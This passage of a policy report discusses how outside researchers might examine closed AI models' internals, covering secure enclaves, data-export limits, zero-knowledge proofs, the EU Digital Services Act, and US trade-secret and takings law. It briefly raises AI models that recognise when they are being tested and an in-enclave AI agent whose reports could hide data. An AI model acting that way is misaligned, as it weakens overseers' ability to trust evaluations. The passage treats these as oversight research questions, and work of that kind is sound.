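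Legal agreements and code review took most of the effort, as they had in 2024. Computing power was not the main obstacle. The project team cites an estimate that this kind of enclave slows calculations by less than 5%.

### From answers to activations

Both pilots tested model outputs. AVERI received the kind of text that any Gemini customer can buy, and the enclave served to keep the prompts secret. Interpretability research would require running code inside the enclave to read or change activations, and a way to release findings without releasing the model.

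The first part already works on an open-weight model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes experiments by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. It ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight Nvidia chips, and recorded activations with a tool from the UK AI Security Institute. The enclave made this work 33% to 38% slower, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use of a model. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave, but they publish timings that show where the delay arises. In one comparison, a job took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool attached, and 2.168 seconds with the tool in an enclave. Most of the slowdown therefore came from reading the activations, which would also slow the work outside an enclave.

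The largest models need far more hardware than Google used for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, the full memory of 25 H100 chips. An enclave for a model that size has to cover many connected machines, and OpenMined warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between them could reveal secrets about the model.

### What could leave the enclave

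Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a closed model internally represents that it is being tested. The researcher sends 10,000 prompts into the enclave, half of them from tests and half from ordinary conversations, and records the activations for the last token of each at one layer of width 8,192. At two bytes per number, they fill about 164 megabytes:

10,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 163,840,000 bytes

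A linear probe trained on these activations has only 8,193 numbers, one weight for each activation and one constant. The probe can be right on anywhere from 0 to 10,000 prompts, so its accuracy has 10,001 possible values and carries at most about 13 bits of information (log₂ 10,001 ≈ 13.3).

| Result | Size | What it would reveal | Could it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 164 megabytes | The layer's width and a detailed record of how the model processed each prompt | No, if the developer wants to prevent copying |
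| The probe | 16 kilobytes | The layer's width and one pattern in its activations | Yes, if the developer accepts that the width becomes known |
| The probe's score for every prompt | 20 kilobytes | How strongly each prompt matched the pattern | Yes, with a limit on how many probes the researcher may run |
| The probe's accuracy | One number | Almost nothing about the weights | Yes, automatically |

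The probe's accuracy is enough to support a claim that the model distinguishes tests from conversations, provided the researcher measures it on prompts not used to train the probe. The individual scores would show which prompts the probe misclassified. To repeat the measurement, other scientists would need the probe itself and an enclave with the same model. Activations are the most useful result for further research, but also the riskiest, because someone with enough of them could reconstruct some weights or train a substitute.

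A dishonest researcher can get around a limit on the size of each result by combining many results. If probes are fitted in the simplest way, 10,000 of them, each singling out one prompt, would normally contain enough information to calculate all 164 megabytes of activations. Accuracy figures are much safer, because even a program that disguised activations as accuracy figures would need nearly 99 million of them to export the same amount. A developer therefore needs to limit the total amount a researcher takes out, as well as check what the code does.

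*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a secure environment where researchers would send requests through a standard interface that returns measurements but not weights. Controls on outgoing data would limit how much they could extract. The proposal describes the enclave technology as ready for use, but the interface still needs to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those already in place.

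If the developer's employees review every result before it leaves the enclave, they learn the findings early and can hold back embarrassing ones under the pretext of security. The two sides can avoid this by agreeing on release rules in advance and having software inside the enclave apply them. For example, the software can check that a result is a single accuracy figure without revealing to the developer which question it answers. If the developer hosts the enclave, however, it can still stop the research by switching the enclave off.

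Interpretability research also conflicts with keeping the architecture secret. An evaluator who sends prompts and reads answers can work with redacted code, but someone who trains a probe has to know which layers exist and where to attach it. The interface could give the layers neutral labels and keep the probe inside the secure environment, so the researcher never learns the layers' widths. This would work for a simple probe, but not for a study of how particular attention heads pass information to one another.

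### Research that changes direction

Approving every experiment in advance slows exploratory work, as it would if researchers uploaded their programs for a developer to review. If each step took as long to approve as the 2024 test, 50 steps would take more than 22 hours of joint calls. That test used public material, so people with real secrets to protect would probably take longer.

The two sides could instead approve a set of tools once and let the researcher use them as often as the total limit allows. For example, the researcher might train probes at any layer, see their accuracy immediately, and need human approval only to export a probe. Most exploration would then be quick, but the researcher still could not search raw activations for patterns that no approved tool measures.

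An AI agent could do some of the inspection inside the enclave, reading raw activations and returning only a short report. This is technically plausible because agents already carry out whole audits of open-weight models. But the report could contain hidden data, and a researcher who cannot see the activations would struggle to notice if the agent misread them.

The enclave could sign a record linking the result to hashes of the weights, the prompts and the code, much as Bicakci proposes for grant applications. Readers of a paper could then check, without seeing the model, that the published accuracy came from that experiment on that model. Ordinary research on closed models does not offer this check. The record would not show whether the researcher had chosen sensible prompts or had tried many other probes first.

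### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof offers similar assurance without special hardware. It shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, then run a researcher's probe and return the score with a proof that it came from those weights and that probe. The researcher could check the proof without seeing the weights or having to trust Intel, AMD or Nvidia. Checking such a proof normally takes much less work than repeating the calculation (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*).

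The proof is slow to produce. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needed up to 15 extra minutes to prove the calculation of one token by a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving 10,000 such calculations one after another would take up to 104 days. The largest models are many times bigger. Bicakci regards such proofs as a medium- to long-term option for large language models.

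The developer would also see the researcher's prompts, because it needs them to run the calculation. Zero-knowledge proofs therefore protect the weights but cannot replace the enclave in tests like AVERI's. Another technique, fully homomorphic encryption, would let the developer run the calculation on encrypted prompts, but according to Bicakci it is still several orders of magnitude too slow for such models. Neither technique limits what the results reveal, so researchers would still face the same argument over what they may take out.

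Jin and colleagues propose spot checks as a cheaper way to verify the calculation. The developer runs the model on its normal hardware and commits to hashes of the activations at the boundaries between groups of layers. The researcher later picks some groups at random, and an enclave recalculates only those. If a developer had falsified a share *f* of the groups, *k* random checks would expose it with this probability:

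1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If the developer falsified 5% of the groups, 60 checks would catch this about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). The enclave never has to hold the whole model, so the method is practical for models too large for one machine. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, applies the same idea to whole data centres. Network equipment would record hashes of the traffic, and an inspector could later demand a random sample of the underlying data for examination in a secure environment.

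### Supervised rooms

The oldest alternative, which needs no cryptography, is for a researcher to visit the developer, work on a locked-down computer in a supervised room, and leave with notes. The researcher can look at raw activations, change plans and follow up surprises immediately, which suits exploratory work much better than a system that requires approval for every result. A researcher can't memorise 164 megabytes of activations, but can remember small details such as a layer's width. The main drawbacks are that the developer can watch the work and that visits take up both sides' time.

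Outside researchers have rarely had such access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) finds that most outside evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems, and describes on-site assessment as still underdeveloped. METR's investigation at OpenAI in summer 2026 was an exception, but it did not include access to activations.

Lawyers have more experience with these rooms, because courts use them when one company has to show another its source code. Authors including Paul Tremblay, Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates obtained a similar arrangement after suing OpenAI for training its models on their books. In September 2024 Robert Illman, a federal magistrate judge in Northern California, approved rules for inspecting the training data in *In re OpenAI ChatGPT Litigation*. OpenAI had to provide the data at its San Francisco office, on a secured computer with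 no internet connection. The authors' lawyers and experts had to sign a confidentiality agreement and could not bring phones or cameras into the room. They could take notes but could not copy the data into them.

The judge's order shows that an AI developer can let even its opponents in a lawsuit inspect closely guarded material. A similar room could let researchers examine activations, but the rules on publication would have to change, because researchers need to publish and the authors' side may use what it learns only for the lawsuit. A developer could check researchers' notes for weights, activations and architectural details without restricting their conclusions.

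## Does the EU's Digital Services Act open AI models to researchers?

The writers who inspected OpenAI's training data had to sue the company first. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, researchers can instead ask a public authority to make a company show them data it keeps secret. The law's access rules apply only to the largest platforms and search engines, which have included ChatGPT since August 2026. Researchers have a reasonable chance of obtaining data about what such a service shows its users. Weights and activations would be much harder to get, and no researcher is known to have received any this way.

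### What Article 40 provides

Article 40 of the DSA covers services that the European Commission has designated as "very large", which means that at least 45 million people in the EU use them in an average month. The companies behind these services must give data to three groups:

| Paragraphs | Who gets access | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | The Commission and the regulator in the country where the company is established | Data needed to check that the company obeys the Act, and explanations of its algorithmic systems |
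| 4 to 11 | Vetted researchers, whom a national regulator has approved for a particular project | Non-public data |
| 12 | Other researchers without commercial interests, including those at non-profit organisations | Data that is publicly accessible on the service |

Regulators have the strongest rights of access. They can require a company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, and the Act's introductory notes mention training data as something they may demand. But they may use this data only to enforce the Act, so it does not help a scientist who wants to check the evidence or build on it.

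Researchers who want non-public data must meet stricter conditions, which the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) summarise. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They may ask only for data that is necessary and proportionate to a study of "systemic risks" in the EU, or of a company's measures against those risks. They must also commit to making their results free to the public, whereas developers' own arrangements with evaluators often let the developer edit or delay a report.

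### One request from start to finish

Suppose a university laboratory in Amsterdam wants to know whether ChatGPT's search function favours some news publishers over others before an election. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), in force since 29 October 2025, sets out most of the procedure:

1. The laboratory considers whether public data would be enough. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish media regulator's guidance, requires this before anyone applies for non-public data.
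2. It applies through an online portal, describing the data it wants, why it needs them, who is paying for the project and how it will protect them. OpenAI must publish a catalogue of available data to help applicants, but they may also ask for data that the catalogue omits.
3. The Dutch regulator makes an initial assessment and forwards the application to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European company. The laboratory can also apply to the Irish regulator directly.
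4. The Irish regulator has 80 working days to send OpenAI a "reasoned request" for the data or tell the laboratory why it will not. It can take longer if it gives its reasons.
5. The reasoned request sets the date by which OpenAI must provide access and the conditions for using the data. OpenAI can ask the regulator to change it.
6. OpenAI provides the data, along with any documentation needed to understand them. It may not restrict standard analytical tools unless the request allows this.

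OpenAI has no say in who may apply, and the regulator decides whether the research question qualifies. This resembles Shevlane's suggestion that an organisation without a commercial interest should decide who may study a model.

### How trade secrets enter

The Irish regulator, known in the Act as a Digital Services Coordinator, must consider trade secrets when it sets the conditions of access. It can take a confidentiality agreement into account, or require the researchers to work in a secure processing environment, where they can analyse the data but not remove it. The operator of that environment must guard against unauthorised copying, log every access and provide enough computing power for the project.

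OpenAI can cite trade secrets again after it receives the request. Under Article 40(5), it has 15 days to ask for an amendment, either because it does not have the data or because giving access would cause "significant vulnerabilities" in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, in particular trade secrets. It must propose another way of giving access or other data that would serve the same purpose. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide. Under the European Commission's rules, it must consider how well the company has substantiated the danger, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the conditions of access already prevent it.

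A company therefore cannot block a request just by proving that it covers a trade secret. The delegated regulation's introductory notes add that commercial considerations are no reason "to automatically refuse access", but can justify stricter conditions. The DSA's own introductory notes go further, saying that a company's commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data that the research needs. Such notes guide regulators and courts but, unlike the articles, do not bind them. A company could also argue that the word "automatically" in the delegated regulation's notes leaves room for a refusal after careful consideration.

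A company that loses can ask for mediation within five working days, at its own expense. The coordinator does not have to take part, and if the talks fail, its decision stands. The company can also go to court at any time. According to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide to the Irish procedure, a company that thinks a researcher is entitled to nothing may have to appeal as soon as the reasoned request arrives.

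The coordinator's first decision can take 80 working days, the request for mediation 5, the appointment of a mediator 20 and the mediation 40, for a total of 145 working days. The amendment procedure can add another 30 calendar days. A disputed request can therefore take more than seven months, even if the coordinator never extends its deadline and nobody goes to court.

If the laboratory obtains a trade secret this way, the company will struggle to sue it for misappropriation, because the EU Trade Secrets Directive treats acquiring a secret as lawful when European law requires or allows it. The laboratory could still be liable if it broke the conditions of access, for example by copying the data out of the secure environment.

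### Which AI services the Act covers

The Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's additional duties, including those on researchers' access, apply by January 2027. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The Commission designated it as a search engine because the Act has no separate category for AI services. A conference talk called this odd, according to a summary in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*.

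The label matters because many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million Europeans who use its search function are only part of its audience. The Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its private messaging. OpenAI could similarly argue that its duties apply only to search.

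OpenAI must assess the risks of its service and of "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may be such a system. Even if chat is not one, they argue, the design of the underlying model, from its training data to the way it ranks sources, affects what people see when they search. A researcher could therefore claim that the Act covers the model that writes the search answers, even if OpenAI also uses it for ordinary chat.

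Some models come under the Act because a company has built them into a service it already covered. Google Search, for instance, was already on the list when Google began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its results. In October 2025, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch asked for data on how these summaries affect traffic to other websites. Its *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* says the summaries hide links to real websites and have named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he left office. The request does not cover the internals of the model that writes the summaries.

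Anthropic has no designated service, so researchers cannot use the Act to ask it for data about Claude. The August additions were still the latest when Peers (2026) updated *Digital Services Act*, his overview of the law, in October.

### Whether weights and activations are data

Article 40 gives researchers access to "data", but *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the delegated regulation defines the word. A model's weights are numbers in a company's files, so they are data in the ordinary sense. The delegated regulation gives many examples of what researchers may request, including users' profiles, the posts they saw, advertising prices, content moderation records and the results of tests on new features. Weights are not among them, but the list is not exhaustive, and the Commission expects it to change.

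Annabell examined companies' comments on a draft of the regulation and found that Amazon and Booking.com wanted to narrow the definition of "data" to raw quantitative datasets. Model weights might meet even that definition. Meta argued that companies should not have to create new data, which is a more serious obstacle for interpretability research.

Developers have little reason to keep activations once a model has answered a prompt. If the Amsterdam laboratory asked for ChatGPT's activations on 10,000 election questions, OpenAI could reply that it holds no such records. The delegated regulation lists the non-existence of data among its examples of justified objections. OpenAI could create the records by running the prompts again, but Article 40 does not clearly entitle the laboratory to have an experiment run for it.

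Readings from a developer's own safety monitors may be easier to obtain. If Google stores the scores of its Gemini probes for a designated service, researchers would be requesting existing data about a content moderation system, which is one of the regulation's examples. The scores would show how often a safeguard was triggered, but researchers could not use them to look for anything the probes do not measure.

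In principle, researchers could get much deeper access by combining several of the delegated regulation's provisions. A coordinator could order a company to place its model's weights in a secure processing environment. The environment's operator would have to provide enough computing power, and the company could not forbid standard software, including tools for recording activations, unless the request allowed that restriction. Researchers could then run the model and record its activations themselves, but could not remove the weights.

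A coordinator is unlikely to order OpenAI to share a model's weights with a laboratory any time soon, because a leak could not be undone. The laboratory would have to show that it needed all the weights, and OpenAI could instead offer to run the laboratory's probe itself and return the scores. The coordinator might well accept that offer.

Researchers have reasons to distrust such offers. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) reports that some platforms proposed a similar arrangement for ordinary data, in which researchers would state their hypotheses and the platforms would test them. The paper compares this to a study of the 2020 US election by Meta and about two dozen academics. The study did not reveal that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms at the time. According to a later independent analysis, the change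 made Meta's platforms appear better at limiting misinformation than they normally are. When the test is a probe, a signed result from an enclave could rule out some tricks of this kind.

Applicants also have to describe the data they want, including its format and scope. This is hard for outsiders who don't know how many layers a model has or what the company records. *Seeing in the dark*, an article on platform research, calls this a problem of "unknown unknowns" and argues that access should extend to data about whole systems. Global Partners Digital's *Data Access for Researchers Within Digital Platforms* (2026) lists the requirement for specific requests among the procedure's main weaknesses. The catalogues can help, but the companies write them.

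### Why recommender systems are easier to reach

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that each person sees, fit Article 40 better than chatbots do because the Act was written for that kind of system. Paragraph 3 names them, and the delegated regulation's examples include data "used to personalise recommendations". According to the Weizenbaum Institute, vetted researchers can request personal recommendation histories and internal documentation.

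Some of a recommender's internals may also qualify. Many recommenders represent each user and each item as an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and predict interest by comparing the two lists. A video platform may store and reuse these lists, so a researcher who requested them would be asking for existing data used to personalise recommendations. The researcher could then train a probe on them to test whether the system in effect sorts users by political opinion, even if it was never given those opinions as data.

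Disclosing the rest of a recommender's weights would raise much the same objections as disclosing a chatbot's. But researchers can learn a good deal about a recommender without them, because the platform records what it recommended and what people then did. There is no equally direct record of why ChatGPT used one source rather than another.

### Research on mechanisms and systemic risk

Even if a model's internals are data, researchers can have them only for work on systemic risks or on measures against those risks. The Act's list of risks covers:

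- illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination
- harm to elections, civic debate and public security
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being

The Amsterdam project fits this list easily, and so would a study of whether ChatGPT infers users' political views and adjusts its answers to them. A study of how a model adds two numbers would not fit, even if it contributed a lot to interpretability. Research on hidden objectives or loss of control also fits poorly, although a researcher could try to present it as a public security question. The EU's Code of Practice for AI models covers those dangers more directly.

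Other projects could qualify as research on a company's safeguards. Suppose OpenAI reports that ChatGPT rarely encourages self-harm in tests. A study of whether the model recognises when it is being tested would help show how far to trust those results. This is probably the best legal argument for examining activations under the Act, because it connects a question about how the model works to one of the risks the Act lists.

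Coordinators will decide how far to accept such arguments. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* notes that access depends entirely on the idea of systemic risk, whose meaning is so disputed that doctoral theses have been written about it. Coordinators can consult independent experts, and would probably need to if a request concerned activations.

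The laboratory must also show that the data are necessary, and the mixed record of interpretability tools weakens its case. OpenAI could cite the success of black-box tools in AuditBench to argue that ordinary prompts would be enough. The laboratory would need a specific reason why they are not, such as evidence that the model detects when it is being tested.

### Results so far

Coordinators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, and AI features were among the subjects. The Commission said the applications were still being assessed. It had called the roundtable to help launch the first requests to companies, so it seems no platform had yet received one.

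By then, the earliest applicants had waited longer than the normal limit, since Pierri and colleagues had expected the first decisions in late February. Matheson likewise found in the first half of 2026 that the Irish regulator had not yet sent a request to any company, and mentioned a report that the regulator had rejected one application. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google, but AlgorithmWatch itself has announced only that it requested access.

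Enforcement has so far concerned public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the Act. One of the three breaches was X's failure to give researchers proper access to public data, partly because its terms of service forbade them to scrape it (collect it automatically). Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reported on 16 July that the Commission had accepted X's compliance plan and given the company six months to carry it out. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency lists similar cases. AliExpress made binding promises in June 2025, and that October the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were also in breach.

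The decision on X may affect research on ChatGPT, because OpenAI's consumer terms also forbid people to extract outputs automatically. Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of "Publicly Accessible"* (2025) explains that paragraph 12 lets researchers scrape what a platform displays to users in its public interface. If ChatGPT's search answers count as publicly accessible, OpenAI may have to make an exception for eligible researchers from January 2027. But ChatGPT writes each answer for one person, unlike a public post on X, and no regulator appears to have decided whether these answers count. An exception would help people who study outputs in bulk, but it would not give them access to the model's internals.

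Researchers complain about cost as well as delay. Pierri and colleagues, who took part in a pilot programme with the Commission and national regulators, write that scientists often need data to win a grant, but need a grant to pay for the time and legal help that an application takes. University legal teams are small compared with those of the platforms, and some platforms hinted in meetings that they might take legal action against researchers. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, researchers seeking public data have also faced stalled requests and poor data.

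Observers disagree about what the slow start means. In late 2025, Tech Policy Press' *In Critical Condition* described the framework as barely alive. De Vreese and Tromble, in *Moving targets, moving politics*, see the companies' delays and legal resistance as a sign that the rules have begun to threaten their power, and urge researchers to persist. The resistance may well show that platforms take the rules seriously, but it is weak evidence that researchers will get the data. A better test will come when a company first contests a coordinator's request by claiming a trade secret.

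## Can governments compel disclosure of trade secrets about AI models?

Governments can force a company to disclose a trade secret, but in the United States they may have to pay for it. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. European law relies more on regulators and courts, which can see the secret and decide how much of it others may learn. Under both systems, it matters who receives the information, because it can remain a trade secret if a regulator keeps it confidential, but publishing it on a website ends that protection.

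### When disclosure becomes a taking

The 1984 case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, was about pesticides. Monsanto had to register each pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency before selling it, and to submit data on its safety. Congress later allowed the agency to publish such data and to use them when it considered competitors' applications. The Court held that whether this took Monsanto's property depended mainly on what the company could reasonably have expected when it handed the data over. The rules had changed twice, so the answer varied with the date:

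| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about confidentiality | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1, 1978 | Openly allowed disclosure of safety data | No |

In the middle period, Monsanto had relied on the government's explicit promise, which the government could not break without compensation. After 1978, the company knew the terms and chose to submit its data in return for permission to sell. Even for the middle period, the Court allowed the disclosure and left Monsanto to claim compensation afterwards.

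Courts usually decide takings claims by weighing three factors from *Penn Central* (1978): the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action, including its public purpose. Occasionally they find a "per se" taking without weighing these factors, for example when the government seizes land outright. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no company that has won a per se claim over a trade secret.

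Some courts have protected trade secrets even when the government had not promised to keep them confidential. A Massachusetts law let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand where this "could reduce risks to public health". In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the tobacco companies. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) reports that the court found the companies' expectation of secrecy reasonable because American law had traditionally let them keep their recipes secret.

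The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has since ruled more favorably for states. An Oregon law requires drug companies to explain large price increases, and the state publishes the reports, withholding trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. Drug makers challenged that exception and lost in August 2025. Judge Lucy Koh's opinion in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) applied the *Penn Central* factors and found that none of them supported the drug makers. Their case was harder to win because they challenged the law as a whole rather than a particular disclosure. Judge Carlos Bea agreed on this issue, though he disagreed with other parts of the ruling. Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception, so companies there could not reasonably expect absolute secrecy.

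The drug makers have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. One of their questions is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect to keep their secrets (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*). In June 2026 the Court asked the federal government for its views (Scherer, 2026, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*).

The AI developer xAI supported the drug makers. Its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) argues that no trade secret is safe if regulation alone defeats a company's expectations. It points out that the Court protected Monsanto even though pesticide makers were also heavily regulated. But the Court protected only the data Monsanto had submitted under an explicit promise. It rejected the claim for the earlier data partly because the industry had long attracted public concern and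 regulation, so *Monsanto* helps xAI less than the brief suggests.

### *xAI v. Bonta*

xAI had its own reason to care about the Oregon case. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, among them the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and kind of data points, any cleaning or processing, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. The law applies to models released since 2022 and makes no exception for trade secrets.

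xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. It claimed that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow. MLex's *xAI files reply, asks court to enjoin California AI data disclosure law* (2026) quotes the secrets it wanted to protect: how much data it uses, where the data come from, and how it puts its datasets together. The day after suing, xAI published a short summary that, by its own account, revealed none of them.

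On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case continues. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not shown that its own were. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI admitted in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and did not allege that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of "generalizations and hypotheticals".

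A company in this position has to describe its secret well enough to prove that it exists, without giving it away. Courts can accept the details under seal, so xAI can still try. OpenAI and Anthropic have made the task harder by publishing summaries of their own. Hattingh thinks it would be highly unusual for a description as general as theirs to contain a trade secret. For instance, a developer can say that it filters its data without revealing the rule it uses.

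Bernal thought xAI's free-speech claim was stronger, but still not likely enough to succeed. Relying heavily on the Oregon ruling, he treated the summaries as commercial speech, which states have more freedom to regulate, because they help people choose between products. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, partly because the evidence did not yet show whether California was demanding more than it needed.

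xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes the arguments. xAI said that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replied that xAI had still not named a specific secret that the law would force it to publish. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, and AB 2013 remains in force.

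The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling for xAI could undermine other disclosure laws, including future ones. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief opposing xAI, which argues that courts should apply a relaxed test when a law requires disclosure of accurate information about commercial products. If xAI wins on free speech grounds, California could lose the law even though no court has found that it requires disclosure of a trade secret.

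### What the case implies for weights

xAI lost the first round because its secrets were vague, a weakness that no developer would have if a state demanded its weights. It could identify the secret exactly, by pointing to a single closely guarded file. Hattingh notes that companies find it easier to claim secrecy for specific, "nuts and bolts" information than for general descriptions, and nothing about a model is more specific than its weights.

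Publication would also destroy nearly all of the weights' commercial value, which makes the first *Penn Central* factor as strong as it can be and gives even a per se claim some chance. California would have to argue that developers had been warned, which would be difficult for models trained before the law passed. Hattingh sees the same weakness in AB 2013, because a company that released a model in 2022 can no longer choose not to release it.

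A law that applied only to future models would resemble the rules Monsanto faced after 1978, but the comparison is imperfect. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court held that selling an ordinary product is not a special benefit that the government can trade for someone's property. A developer would argue that selling access to a chatbot is also the sale of an ordinary product. If the developer won, the government would owe it the market value of the weights, which could be billions of dollars for a leading model. Publishing the weights would also make a dangerous model available to anyone, so a legislature has little reason to require it.

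Information between these extremes is harder to classify. A developer would struggle to show much economic harm from having to publish only a probe's accuracy, but would have a stronger claim if it had to publish the probe itself and its training data.

### Redactions in California and New York

Most American disclosure laws avoid the takings problem by letting companies redact their trade secrets. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

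California's law lets a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act also permits trade secret redactions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law closely. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

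Neither law requires anyone to publish weights or activations, and the redactions could hide what researchers most need to know about internals. Suppose a developer reports using probes to check whether its model was hiding dangerous abilities. To judge that check, an outsider would need to know how often the probes gave false alarms and which kinds of deception they had missed. The developer could black out these details, claiming that they reveal its testing method.

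SB 53 provides some protection against abuse of redactions. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Since the developer must keep the full text, an investigator could later obtain it. But the law does not set up routine checks of redactions, and outsiders have no procedure for challenging one they suspect is unjustified.

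### Hattingh's two repairs

Hattingh criticised both laws in September 2025, while they were still bills, and the enacted versions do not resolve his main objections. A company can still redact real trade secrets that the public needs to know to understand a danger. It can also redact information that is only arguably secret, because nobody checks whether it qualifies as a trade secret.

His first repair is a public-interest exception. A developer could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that people need in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or about the developer's plans for managing them. It could still redact for other reasons, such as public safety, and the law could exempt weights by name. The second is a way to contest redactions:

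1. The developer sends its redactions to the attorney general, with its reasons.
2. The attorney general checks them against the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can defend the redaction or suggest another way to convey the information.
4. The developer publishes the corrected document.

Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking already let officials contest claims of secrecy.

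Hattingh considers the exception the more important repair, partly because of *Monsanto*. If the law protects every trade secret now, developers may later argue that they invested relying on that protection, and a stricter law could then be a taking. Judge Bea's reasoning in the Oregon case supports this view, since an old exception defeated the companies' expectations.

However, the danger may be smaller for AI than for pesticides. Monsanto's safety data stayed valuable for years, while developers replace their leading models within months, so a legislature that tightened the rules for future models would soon cover most of the models that matter. Permission to redact is also weaker than the explicit promise Monsanto received.

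Developers can object that the exception would be a taking, as in *Reilly*. Hattingh's wording is more defensible than the Massachusetts law because it applies only where disclosure is necessary to inform the public, not merely helpful. Developers can also object that they would invest less in new safety tests if they had to publish them for rivals to copy. The third step of the review partly answers this objection, since a developer could offer a test's error rates instead of its design.

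Oregon's experience raises a more practical doubt. Koh records that drug companies had made 4,865 trade secrecy claims in 1,112 reports by May 2020. The drug makers told the court, citing the state agency's annual report, that the total had passed 10,500 by December 2023. By August 2025, the state had never used the public-interest exception to publish any of the information claimed as secret. An exception can therefore influence what companies expect without revealing anything to the public. That makes Hattingh's second repair seem at least as important as his first, and it would need officials who understand AI well enough to tell a real secret from an embarrassing result.

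### What the EU can demand

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, much as in California, but they give the more sensitive information to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. If the office asks, a developer must hand over documentation that includes the model's architecture, number of parameters and training process.

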